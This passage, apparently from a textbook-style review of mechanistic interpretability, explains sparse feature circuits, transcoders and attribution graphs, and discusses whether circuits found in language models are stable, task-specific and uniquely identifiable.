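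## Circuits made of features

A circuit made of attention heads and MLP layers shows where in a model a behaviour takes place, but each of its nodes has many functions. Sparse autoencoders let researchers return to the 2020 definition, in which a circuit's nodes are features.

### Latents as nodes

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built such circuits in Pythia-70M, the smallest of the Pythia models. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream of every layer. They kept what the SAEs failed to reconstruct as an error term ε:

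h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + ε

This equation is exact, so one can treat the latents and the errors as steps in the model's own computation without changing its output. Each latent at each token position becomes a node, and so does each error, although nobody can interpret the errors. The errors accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance.

The behaviour was subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", even though the plural "managers" is closer to the verb. Marks and colleagues used four sentence structures and pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. They estimated each node's effect by averaging gradients, much as EAP-IG does, and kept the nodes and edges whose effects exceeded a threshold. They measured faithfulness as a ratio:

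faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the model's preference for the correct verb form, C is the circuit, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. A perfect circuit scores 1.

Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the latents' advantage, because the circuits could include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely reduced performance.

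They also annotated one circuit in full, for sentences like the one about the athlete. To keep the work manageable, they raised the threshold, which left 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning that the circuit covers about a fifth of the behaviour. The circuit has two pathways that are easy to follow. In one, latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs in general. In the other, latents that detect the boundary of the relative clause help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model needs it.

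Marks and colleagues then used a circuit to repair a classifier trained on Pythia-70M's activations to tell biographies of professors from those of nurses. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it could succeed by detecting gender. Using a technique they named SHIFT, they found the circuit behind the classifier's accuracy, inspected each of its 67 latents, and set to zero the 55 they judged irrelevant to the profession. The table gives percentages on test data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where chance is 50%, and the last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

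| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After SHIFT and retraining on the biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| After removing 55 neurons | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The researchers used the balanced data, which SHIFT did not use, to help choose the 55 neurons, so the neurons did worse despite an advantage. The experiment is a good test of the latents' labels, since bad labels would have led the researchers to remove the wrong latents. Still, gender is easy to spot in a biography. SHIFT may work less well when the misleading signal is subtler, because a person can only remove a bias they recognise.

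### Transcoders

The edges in these circuits describe how one latent affects another on a particular input. Suppose an earlier latent of strength z affects a later one through a single MLP neuron, which outputs z − 2 if z is above 2 and 0 otherwise. A small change in z has no effect at z = 1 but passes through in full at z = 3. In a real MLP layer, the influence runs through thousands of neurons, and other latents also affect which of them are on.

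*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses surnames to illustrate a limit of patching on a single text. Patching may show that a latent for Polish surnames activates a latent after the MLP layer, but not whether English surnames would also activate that later latent, or whether Polish surnames always do.

Their solution was to replace the MLP layer with a *transcoder*, which looks like an SAE but has a different target. It takes in what the MLP layer receives, h′, and predicts what the layer puts out, m:

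z = ReLU(W_enc h′ + b_enc)

m̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖m − m̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

As in an SAE, there are many latents, only a few are active at a time, and each has an encoder direction e and a decoder direction d. What latent i in one layer contributes to the input of latent j in a later layer, at the same token, is

zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The dot product dᵢ · eⱼ depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. If it is 0.5, the earlier latent adds 2 to the later latent's input when the earlier latent has strength 4, and nothing when it is off. Dunefsky and colleagues thus separate the link between two latents from the strength of the earlier latent on a given text. If the influence passes through an attention head, it also depends on the head's attention weight from one token to the other.

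Dunefsky and colleagues also compared encoder directions with input token vectors. For one latent in GPT-2 Small, the best matches included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so they could guess that it detected Polish surnames before seeing it fire on any text. Liu and Deng later made the same kind of comparison for SAEs.

Transcoders offer this convenience with little loss of interpretability. In a blind inspection of 50 latents of each kind, the researchers found 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable. On three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also matched or exceeded SAEs in sparsity and in how well they preserved the model's predictions. However, a transcoder replaces the MLP layer, which an SAE leaves in place, so it carries the added risk that it can produce the right output by a different method from the one the layer uses.

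Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to *cross-layer transcoders*. A latent in one of these reads the residual stream at a single layer but helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If z₁, z₂ and so on are now the vectors of latent strengths in each layer, the prediction for layer l is

m̂ₗ = W₁→ₗ z₁ + W₂→ₗ z₂ + … + Wₗ→ₗ zₗ

where each W is a separate decoder matrix from one layer to another.

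| Dictionary | Takes in | Predicts |
|---|---|---|
| SAE | An activation at one point | The same activation |
| Transcoder | The input of one MLP layer | The output of that layer |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at each layer | The outputs of the MLP layers from there on |

Cross-layer transcoders shorten paths when a model strengthens the same information over several layers. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then asks about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer version reduced these to latents in the first layer. In another comparison on a single prompt, paths from input to output averaged 2.3 in length with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. But the original model may go through those intermediate steps. Ameisen and colleagues noticed that the Copenhagen and Denmark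 latents in the longer graph reinforced one another, which the shorter graph does not show.

### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, used cross-layer transcoders to draw *attribution graphs*, which trace how a model arrives at one particular token. One of their prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The procedure is as follows:

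1. Build a *replacement model*, in which the transcoder's predictions stand in for the output of every MLP layer. The attention heads stay as they are.
2. Adapt it to the prompt. Run the original model, record its attention patterns and the factors by which layer normalisation rescales the stream, and hold both fixed. Then add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the true MLP output. On this prompt, the result has exactly the same output as the original.
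3. Draw the graph. Its nodes are the active latents, the input tokens, the errors and the likely output tokens. The weight of an edge from node s to node t is the strength of s multiplied by the total weight of all direct routes from s to t, including those through the fixed attention heads.
4. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
5. Label the remaining latents and group those with similar roles into *supernodes*. Three latents fire on different forms of the word "digital", for example, and here all that matters is that the word starts with D.
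6. Change the latents of a supernode in the original model, and compare the effects with what the graph predicts.

The second step makes the edges easy to interpret. Once the attention patterns and the scaling are fixed, the only nonlinear operation left is the threshold at which each latent switches on, so a latent's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. The errors have no incoming edges because nobody knows what produces them.

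Pruning needs a measure of indirect influence. Ameisen and colleagues made all edge weights positive and rescaled them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these weights, the influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

For instance, a path with edges of 0.5 and 0.4 contributes 0.2. With the default settings, pruning keeps about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. A graph's completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes that the graph accounts for. For one acronym prompt, the researchers could choose between graphs of 236, 55 and 27 nodes, with completeness scores of 0.87, 0.70 and 0.58 respectively.

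Without error terms, the replacement model is only a rough copy of the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on prompts that an 18-layer research model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model built with their largest transcoder (10 million latents), without error terms, chose the same next token as the research model in half of the cases.

The corrected version matches the original model's output exactly but may still work differently, so the procedure ends with interventions. Across pairs of latents, the graph's predicted influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the earlier latent from the original model. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.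 The graphs are therefore more reliable for nearby steps than for long chains.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million latents. In their introductory example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

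Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both routes. On the two-step route, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas. The word "capital" activates latents the researchers labelled "say a capital", which promote the names of capitals. These and the Texas latents activate "say Austin" latents, which raise the logit of "Austin". The graph also contains direct positive edges from Dallas latents to Austin latents, a shortcut that skips Texas.

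They then tested the graph by inhibiting one group of latents at a time, setting its latents to a negative multiple of their normal strength. They had fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects. When they inhibited the Dallas latents, the Texas latents became weaker, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital. The place and the type of answer therefore seem to reach the output along partly separate paths.

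In the most persuasive test, Lindsey and colleagues swapped the model's latents for one state with those for another. They first ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with latents for California where the Texas ones had been. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas latents and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this answer. Some other swaps, where the inserted place was not a US state, required stronger changes.

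In these experiments, changes to the output are better evidence than changes to other latents, because the researchers hold the activations up to a chosen layer at their altered values. Any latent before that layer is therefore bound to respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the model's output as the most important check. In the methods paper, Ameisen and colleagues say they usually tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect, so the tests confirm the direction of an effect more than its size.

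Addition is a stricter test because the graph suggests a specific number. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one pathway to work out the last digit and others to estimate the size of the answer. Some latents act like entries in a table, such as one that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for the 9 should give 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The results still supported the division into pathways, since both answers were wrong only in the last digit.

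### Where attribution graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes and say that even in those cases they explain only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The cases show that certain mechanisms exist, but they are not a representative sample of what the model does.

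One cause of failure is that the transcoder misses part of the computation. In the rescaled graph, all influence on the output begins either at an input token or at an error. In representative graphs for one prompt, 61% of this influence came from input tokens with a cross-layer transcoder, and 37% with ordinary transcoders. The rest came from errors. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a model refusing a request for malware that was spelled strangely to get past the model's safeguards. Almost all the nodes on the strangely spelled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

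The second cause is attention. An attribution graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position, because the method holds the attention patterns fixed. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which "Aunt Sally" appears early in a text and the model later has to continue "Aunt". An induction circuit explains this well, since its head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Aunt". The attribution graph shows only that "Sally" in the text led to "Sally" in the output. On this kind of problem, the newer method reveals less than the study of attention heads did in 2021.

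Could researchers add the missing part? If the streams at positions i and j are both sums of latents, the attention score hᵢᵀ W_QK hⱼ becomes a sum over pairs, with one term for each combination of a latent at i and a latent at j:

z_a z_b (d_aᵀ W_QK d_b)

With 100 active latents at each position, a single head has 10,000 terms for each pair of tokens. Several heads may also perform one function together, so studying them one at a time could mislead. Liu and Deng take a simpler approach, multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the query and key matrices of the next layer's heads to measure how much the latent changes where a position attends and how strongly other positions attend to it. Latents affect attention most in the middle layers. This measure avoids computing a term for every pair of latents, but it therefore cannot show which latent at one position matches which latent at another.

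Attribution graphs also leave out inactive latents, even when their inactivity matters. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question. These are on by default, and latents for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model gave an answer therefore requires knowing why those latents were off. Lindsey and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about known and unknown people, because a single graph would not have revealed it.

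Latent splitting, a fault that transcoders share with SAEs, makes graphs hard to compare. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Grouping latents by hand solves this for one prompt, but the next prompt may activate a different subset.

### One prompt or all of them

The weights in the curve circuits of 2020 apply to every image. An attribution graph describes only one prompt, so its nodes meet the 2020 definition of a circuit better than its edges do. Ameisen and colleagues say that they aim to find a circuit whose units and connections are interpretable and valid everywhere, and that attribution graphs fall short of this.

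In principle, transcoders make such a circuit possible, because the weight between two latents is a dot product that doesn't depend on the text. In practice, the weights contain interference. Millions of latents share the same residual stream and their directions overlap, so two latents can have a large weight between them even if they never fire on the same text, in which case the weight has no effect on what the model does. When the researchers listed the strongest connections of a latent that promotes names of games, many had no clear relation to games.

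Weighting each connection by how often the two latents fire together removed many of the irrelevant ones, but it also ranked some connections with tiny weights highly. The method also handles inhibition badly. If one latent reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, so their connection disappears from the list.

Ameisen and colleagues got better results by restricting the question to addition. They took the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the latents that were active on at least ten of them. Most connections between these latents made sense. For example, latents that promote numbers ending in 5 received input from the latents for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. This comes close to the 2020 ideal, but only for arithmetic, where researchers can test a latent on every possible input.

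### Tools and replications

Training cross-layer transcoders takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimated about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI processor, for a Google model with 9 billion parameters. Anthropic has since released an open-source library for finding circuits, developed by Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski. On the website Neuronpedia, it has also published graphs that nobody has analysed yet. On the same site, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe replications and extensions of the method by researchers from Anthropic, which invented it, and from Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. By 2026, Barez and colleagues had given circuit discovery with replacement models its own section in their survey, alongside the older methods based on patching.

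### Models with few connections

Researchers use transcoders and SAEs to look for readable parts in a model that nobody designed to be readable. Some researchers have proposed dividing up the model's weights instead of its activations, and others change how the model learns. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (OpenAI, 2025), for example, uses *weight-sparse training*, which forces most of the model's weights to be zero.

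Training a model so that most of its weights are zero addresses a problem that Olah and colleagues met with polysemantic neurons, where a connection between two neurons could mean many things. If a neuron takes input from 1,000 others, a researcher has 1,000 incoming weights to consider. If only one weight in a hundred can differ from zero, about ten remain, and the researcher can look at each one. The circuit consists of the model's own parts and weights, so it involves no error term and no replacement model that could work differently from the original.

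The drawback of this approach is that it requires training a new model. A circuit in a weight-sparse model explains Claude 3.5 Haiku, or any other model already in use, only if the two models compute things in the same way. How useful the approach is for understanding ordinary models therefore depends partly on universality. Barez and colleagues group it with other methods that make a model interpretable by design, such as training with sparse attention.

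### Plain neurons after all

Researchers may also have given up on neurons too soon. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. These comparisons often treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's *output* as neurons. Like the residual stream, the output has no privileged basis, whereas the long middle vector inside the layer does. Marks and colleagues' figure of 1,500 neurons has the same problem, since they trained their SAEs on component outputs and the residual stream and used the coordinates of those same vectors as neurons.

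Arora and colleagues repeated the subject–verb test on Llama 3.1 8B, which has more than 100 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. For each sentence structure, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find circuits and 40 others to test them. Using the middle vector instead of the output made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents.

Arora and colleagues closed this gap by scoring the nodes differently. They replaced integrated gradients with relevance patching, which treats each nonlinear step as a linear one that gives the same result on the current input. For example, the activation function in this model multiplies a number x by a factor that depends on x, and relevance patching holds that factor fixed. The method needs one backward pass instead of ten. With these scores, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness.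 Removing those neurons left the model almost unable to do the task, so little was missing from the circuit.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the case of cities, states and capitals on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They found small sets of neurons for single steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering them. The two-step recall is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the transcoder. Using neurons also requires no extra training and leaves no error term, because they are already part of the model.

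These results conflict less than they seem to with those of Ameisen and colleagues, who found transcoders clearly better than neurons. They set weakly active neurons to zero and also scored how interpretable the units were. The agreement test of Arora and colleagues measures how many nodes a circuit needs, and a small circuit can consist of neurons that each respond to several unrelated things. This may matter little in a narrow task, where most of those things never appear, but it makes the neurons' labels less trustworthy in other settings. The SAEs in the main comparison also came from one family, Llama Scope, and Cho and colleagues' results on removing latents suggest that the choice of family can affect such findings.

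Li and Subramani cite the findings in favor of neurons as their reason for using neurons instead of transcoder latents in the finer-grained part of their study. In that part, they found that few neurons recur from one example of a task to the next.

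## Whether a circuit is stable across inputs and specific to its task

If a language model used a separate mechanism for each task, a complete set of circuits would be about as hard to understand as the model itself. Circuit research is more useful if the parts it finds are also used in other tasks, but parts used in every task explain little about any particular one. A circuit should also describe how the model handles most examples of its task, which researchers have only recently begun to check systematically.

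### Parts that recur across tasks

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, using path patching to find a circuit for each. One task was indirect object identification. In the other, the prompt lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

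The coloured-objects circuit works much like the indirect-object one. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect the repeated word, here "pencil", and name movers copy a colour into the prediction. The circuits differ only in the step between, where the coloured-objects circuit uses heads that Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers instead of inhibition heads. Content gatherers pass on what the question is about, which points the movers towards the right colour rather than away from a wrong answer.

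Among the most important heads, 25 belonged to both circuits, 4 only to the indirect-object circuit and 3 only to the coloured-objects circuit. The Jaccard index of the two circuits is therefore

J = 25 / (25 + 4 + 3) = 0.78

Later papers cite this 78% overlap. The 25 shared heads make up a larger share of each individual circuit, 86% of the 29 heads in one and 89% of the 28 in the other.

GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. It always named one of the three colours, but its inhibition heads spread their attention over all three. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and a negative name mover to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The rise is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers needed to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend, and the negative name mover lowers the logit of whatever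 it attends to. Better evidence is that the downstream movers then attended less to the wrong colours, as the indirect-object circuit predicts.

Such an overlap may mean that the tasks share an algorithm, which here would be a general procedure for choosing one of several candidates in the prompt. Or almost every task may need the shared heads, in which case the overlap is weak evidence of a specific link between these two. Merullo and colleagues favoured a shared algorithm and pointed out that the circuit for completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" has essentially no heads in common with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Small. But that is only one contrasting task, and the comparison covers attention heads but not MLP layers.

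### Stable or specific, but rarely both

Li and Subramani designed their 2026 study to distinguish these two readings. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with at most about 4 billion parameters. For each task, they found circuits on 1,000 examples and measured the effect of removing them on 200 others. They did this once with attention heads and MLP layers ("components") as nodes and once with individual neurons.

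As in their comparison of methods, the circuit Cᵢ for input i is its top 10% of nodes, and the task's circuit S is the nodes found in at least half of these. Reuse measures how much of Cᵢ the task's circuit covers:

reuse = average over all inputs of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

For example, an input whose circuit has 20 nodes, 17 of them in S, contributes 85%. To measure how specific a circuit is, Li and Subramani set all its nodes to zero. The specificity gap for task A is

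(accuracy lost on A without A's circuit) − (average accuracy lost on A without another task's circuit)

If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing one of the other five circuits lowers it by 59 points on average, the gap is 1 point.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, relevance patching | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
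| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component-level circuits therefore stay much the same across inputs but are hardly specific to their task. Neuron-level circuits are task-specific, but their neurons vary from input to input. Removing the few neurons that do recur usually did far more harm than removing random neurons. In indirect object identification, however, removing the neuron-level circuit left accuracy unchanged.

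The gap of 0.7 points probably exaggerates how alike the component-level circuits are. EAP-IG tends to select MLP layers, and a model that has lost many of them may fail at every task. Once accuracy is as low as it can go, removing the right circuit cannot lower it more than removing the wrong one. The result does not depend on setting activations to zero, since the gap was still only 1.6 points when Li and Subramani replaced them with averages.

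In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 MLP layers and three attention heads belonged to all six circuits. One of the heads mostly attended to the marker that opens the text, which researchers usually take as a sign that a head is idle. The other two attended to whatever was relevant to the task. Components that belonged to only one of two circuits were not specific either, since removing them generally hurt other tasks about as much as their own. Addition was the exception, as removing the components exclusive to its circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

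These findings show that overlap alone is poor evidence for a shared algorithm, because the circuits for addition and science questions overlap too. They don't refute Merullo and colleagues, who compared only attention heads, whereas most of the overlap here comes from MLP layers. Li and Subramani add that reuse need not be a defect of the circuits, because training may favour general-purpose parts that support many behaviours. Those parts would then be worth studying for their own sake.

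The choice of method also made a large difference. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, compared with 0.23 between the two methods' circuits for the *same* task. Two circuits of 23 components each would share 16 or 17 components at the first value and 8 or 9 at the second. When two papers report different circuits, the difference may therefore come from the methods rather than the tasks.

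### Several mechanisms within one task

Low reuse could mean that a method is noisy or that the model handles different examples of a task differently. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) first showed that standard methods would not detect such differences. They mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and entity binding, in equal parts and looked for a single circuit. In entity binding, the prompt says which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in a given box. The table gives the faithfulness of three circuits of equal size in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 is no better than an empty circuit.

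| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed examples does well on both tasks, although each of the two separate circuits fails on the other's task. Almost all of its edges come from those two circuits, so it combines two mechanisms. A researcher could not tell this from the circuit's faithfulness alone.

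Rai, Geva and Yao then looked for the same thing within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing, for instance, the number of people in a sentence, the grammar, or whether the people had names or letters. For each pair of variants, they tested whether the circuit found on one worked on the other, allowing for noise. Across three models and 136 pairs, the circuits transferred in both directions in 43 cases, in only one direction in 86, and in neither direction in 7.

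The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms, and they occurred only in indirect object identification and entity binding. Transfer in one direction is harder to interpret, since one mechanism may include the other. The totals depend heavily on entity binding, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for retrieving the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position and 0.27 on the eighth. By contrast, all nine pairs of sequence-completion variants, the kind of task that induction heads perform, transferred in both directions.

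The evidence is mixed on whether the circuit for identifying indirect objects is stable across prompts. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes that researchers should not assume either that a circuit will be reused in a new setting or that it won't. It cites Nainani and colleagues (2024), who changed the prompts and found that the model reused the known circuit with some additional input edges. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco and colleagues (2026) identified a circuit for each prompt separately and found that the circuits formed distinct clusters. The same heads received systematically different signals in different clusters. These signals corresponded to different ways of identifying the right name, a difference that a list of heads would not show.

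### Different circuits for the same computation

Circuits can also differ while computing the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave five Pythia models sequences to copy and varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training data. For each model, they ran ACDC three times on each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, producing 75 circuits in total. The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and had different edges.

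The models seem to copy rare and common words by largely the same mechanism, though differences between the circuits found for each band could easily suggest otherwise. The edges found for one band also helped with the others, and in every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands made no reliable difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this misleading appearance of separate mechanisms *phantom specialization*. Repeated runs on the same band also produced different edges, probably because ACDC has trouble with redundancy.

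To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Removing components confirmed that six of these models used separate parts for the two rules, and the tests correctly distinguished their circuits. This makes the negative result on copying fairly convincing, although it doesn't rule out differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

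Transfer tests are thus more informative than counts of shared edges, and Rai, Geva and Yao were right to rely on them. But phantom specialization does not explain every disagreement. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices researchers make when evaluating a circuit and reported that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

The way researchers compare circuits can make them look more similar than they are. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short formal proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero, listing the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit. The lists had an average Jaccard index of 0.666, but this overlap came mostly from how the software broke ties. Many heads had the same number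 of connections, and the software chose among them in numerical order in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell to 0.028.

A random baseline also changes the interpretation of other results. Groups of connections in the two models had an index of 0.163, while random groups chosen with the same scores reached 0.155. Two extractions from a single model agreed at 0.78 to 0.80, but random sets of the same size reached 0.75 to 0.77. Sheng and Fu recommend that papers report their selection rule, how they break ties, and the overlap expected by chance.

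Their study also found encouraging evidence of specificity. In the sparse model, circuits for proofs with several rules used some components that the circuits for single rules did not. Removing these components lowered accuracy on the proofs with several rules from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the proof, but left it at 99.5% or higher on the single rules. A circuit can therefore have parts that matter for one task but not for closely related ones, at least in a model trained to have few connections.

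### The identifiability problem

The disagreements described so far might come from imperfect methods. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a perfect method would find a single answer. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. By analogy, a mechanistic explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the field's criteria.

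Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every subgraph as its own network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate and found an average of about 536 valid interpretations per circuit, more than 45,000 in total.

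A single neuron can have several interpretations, depending on which activations we count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if we set the threshold at 0.5 and AND if we set it at 1.5. An interpretation is valid only if the later neurons also make sense under it, but many interpretations meet this condition.

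Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit did not yield a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for computing XOR and searched for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's intermediate steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so the network could be said to implement both.

These counts overstate the disagreement, because many of the 85 circuits may differ only by a neuron that contributes nothing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that adding such a neuron always gives another faithful circuit unless circuits are required to be minimal. The two algorithms for XOR are a more serious problem, since they describe different intermediate steps. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits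 rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer, which gives some hope that language models will also have fewer, since they learn many tasks.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in GPT-2. Their method searches for a circuit, then searches again with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. For indirect object identification, it produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges with only 96 in common. When the researchers set all other edges to zero, each circuit scored the correct name above the incorrect one in every test example. Chen and colleagues conclude that both circuits are real mechanisms that coexist when the model runs normally, and that each circuit researchers find is one of many valid circuits for the task.

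Their figures cast some doubt on the first part. Removing the first circuit's edges from the full model lowered accuracy to 46%, even though about 93% of the second circuit remained. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or some of the other edges left in the model interfere with the second circuit unless the researchers remove them too. If other edges interfere, the second circuit's ability to do the task in isolation doesn't show that the intact model relies on it.

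In pretrained models, the problem may also depend on the example. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in models from three families. It found that alternative sets of neurons were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

### Finer nodes, stricter tests and several valid answers

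One reply is that components are too coarse, and that the disagreements would shrink if the nodes were features. Li and Subramani tested this with SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B and found that circuits made of latents were about as specific as those made of neurons and only slightly more stable. Franco and colleagues keep heads as the nodes but also describe the signals that pass between them. When they gave a model the indirect-object task in several languages, it reused the same components, but the signals were often specific to a language. This suggests that a circuit can be stable at one level of description and specific at another.

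Researchers can also make the tests stricter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with two nodes, A and B, that both copy an input X, and an output that is 1 if either node is 1. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. But if we set B to 1 while X is 0, the full model outputs 1 and the circuit {A} still outputs 0. Testing each node in this way leaves {A, B} as the only correct answer.

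For real models, one stricter test can be to keep only the edges that a method selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of each selected component, which raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues. Another can be to search exhaustively. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task, which was possible only because the researchers had first narrowed the search to those heads.

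Algorithms that remove one node at a time give no such guarantee, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves with a tiny network. For inputs x between 0 and 1, three nodes each have the value x, and the output is the first minus the second plus the third, which is also x. Removing any one of them changes the output to 0 or 2x, so the algorithm keeps all three, even though either the first or the third alone would give the correct output.

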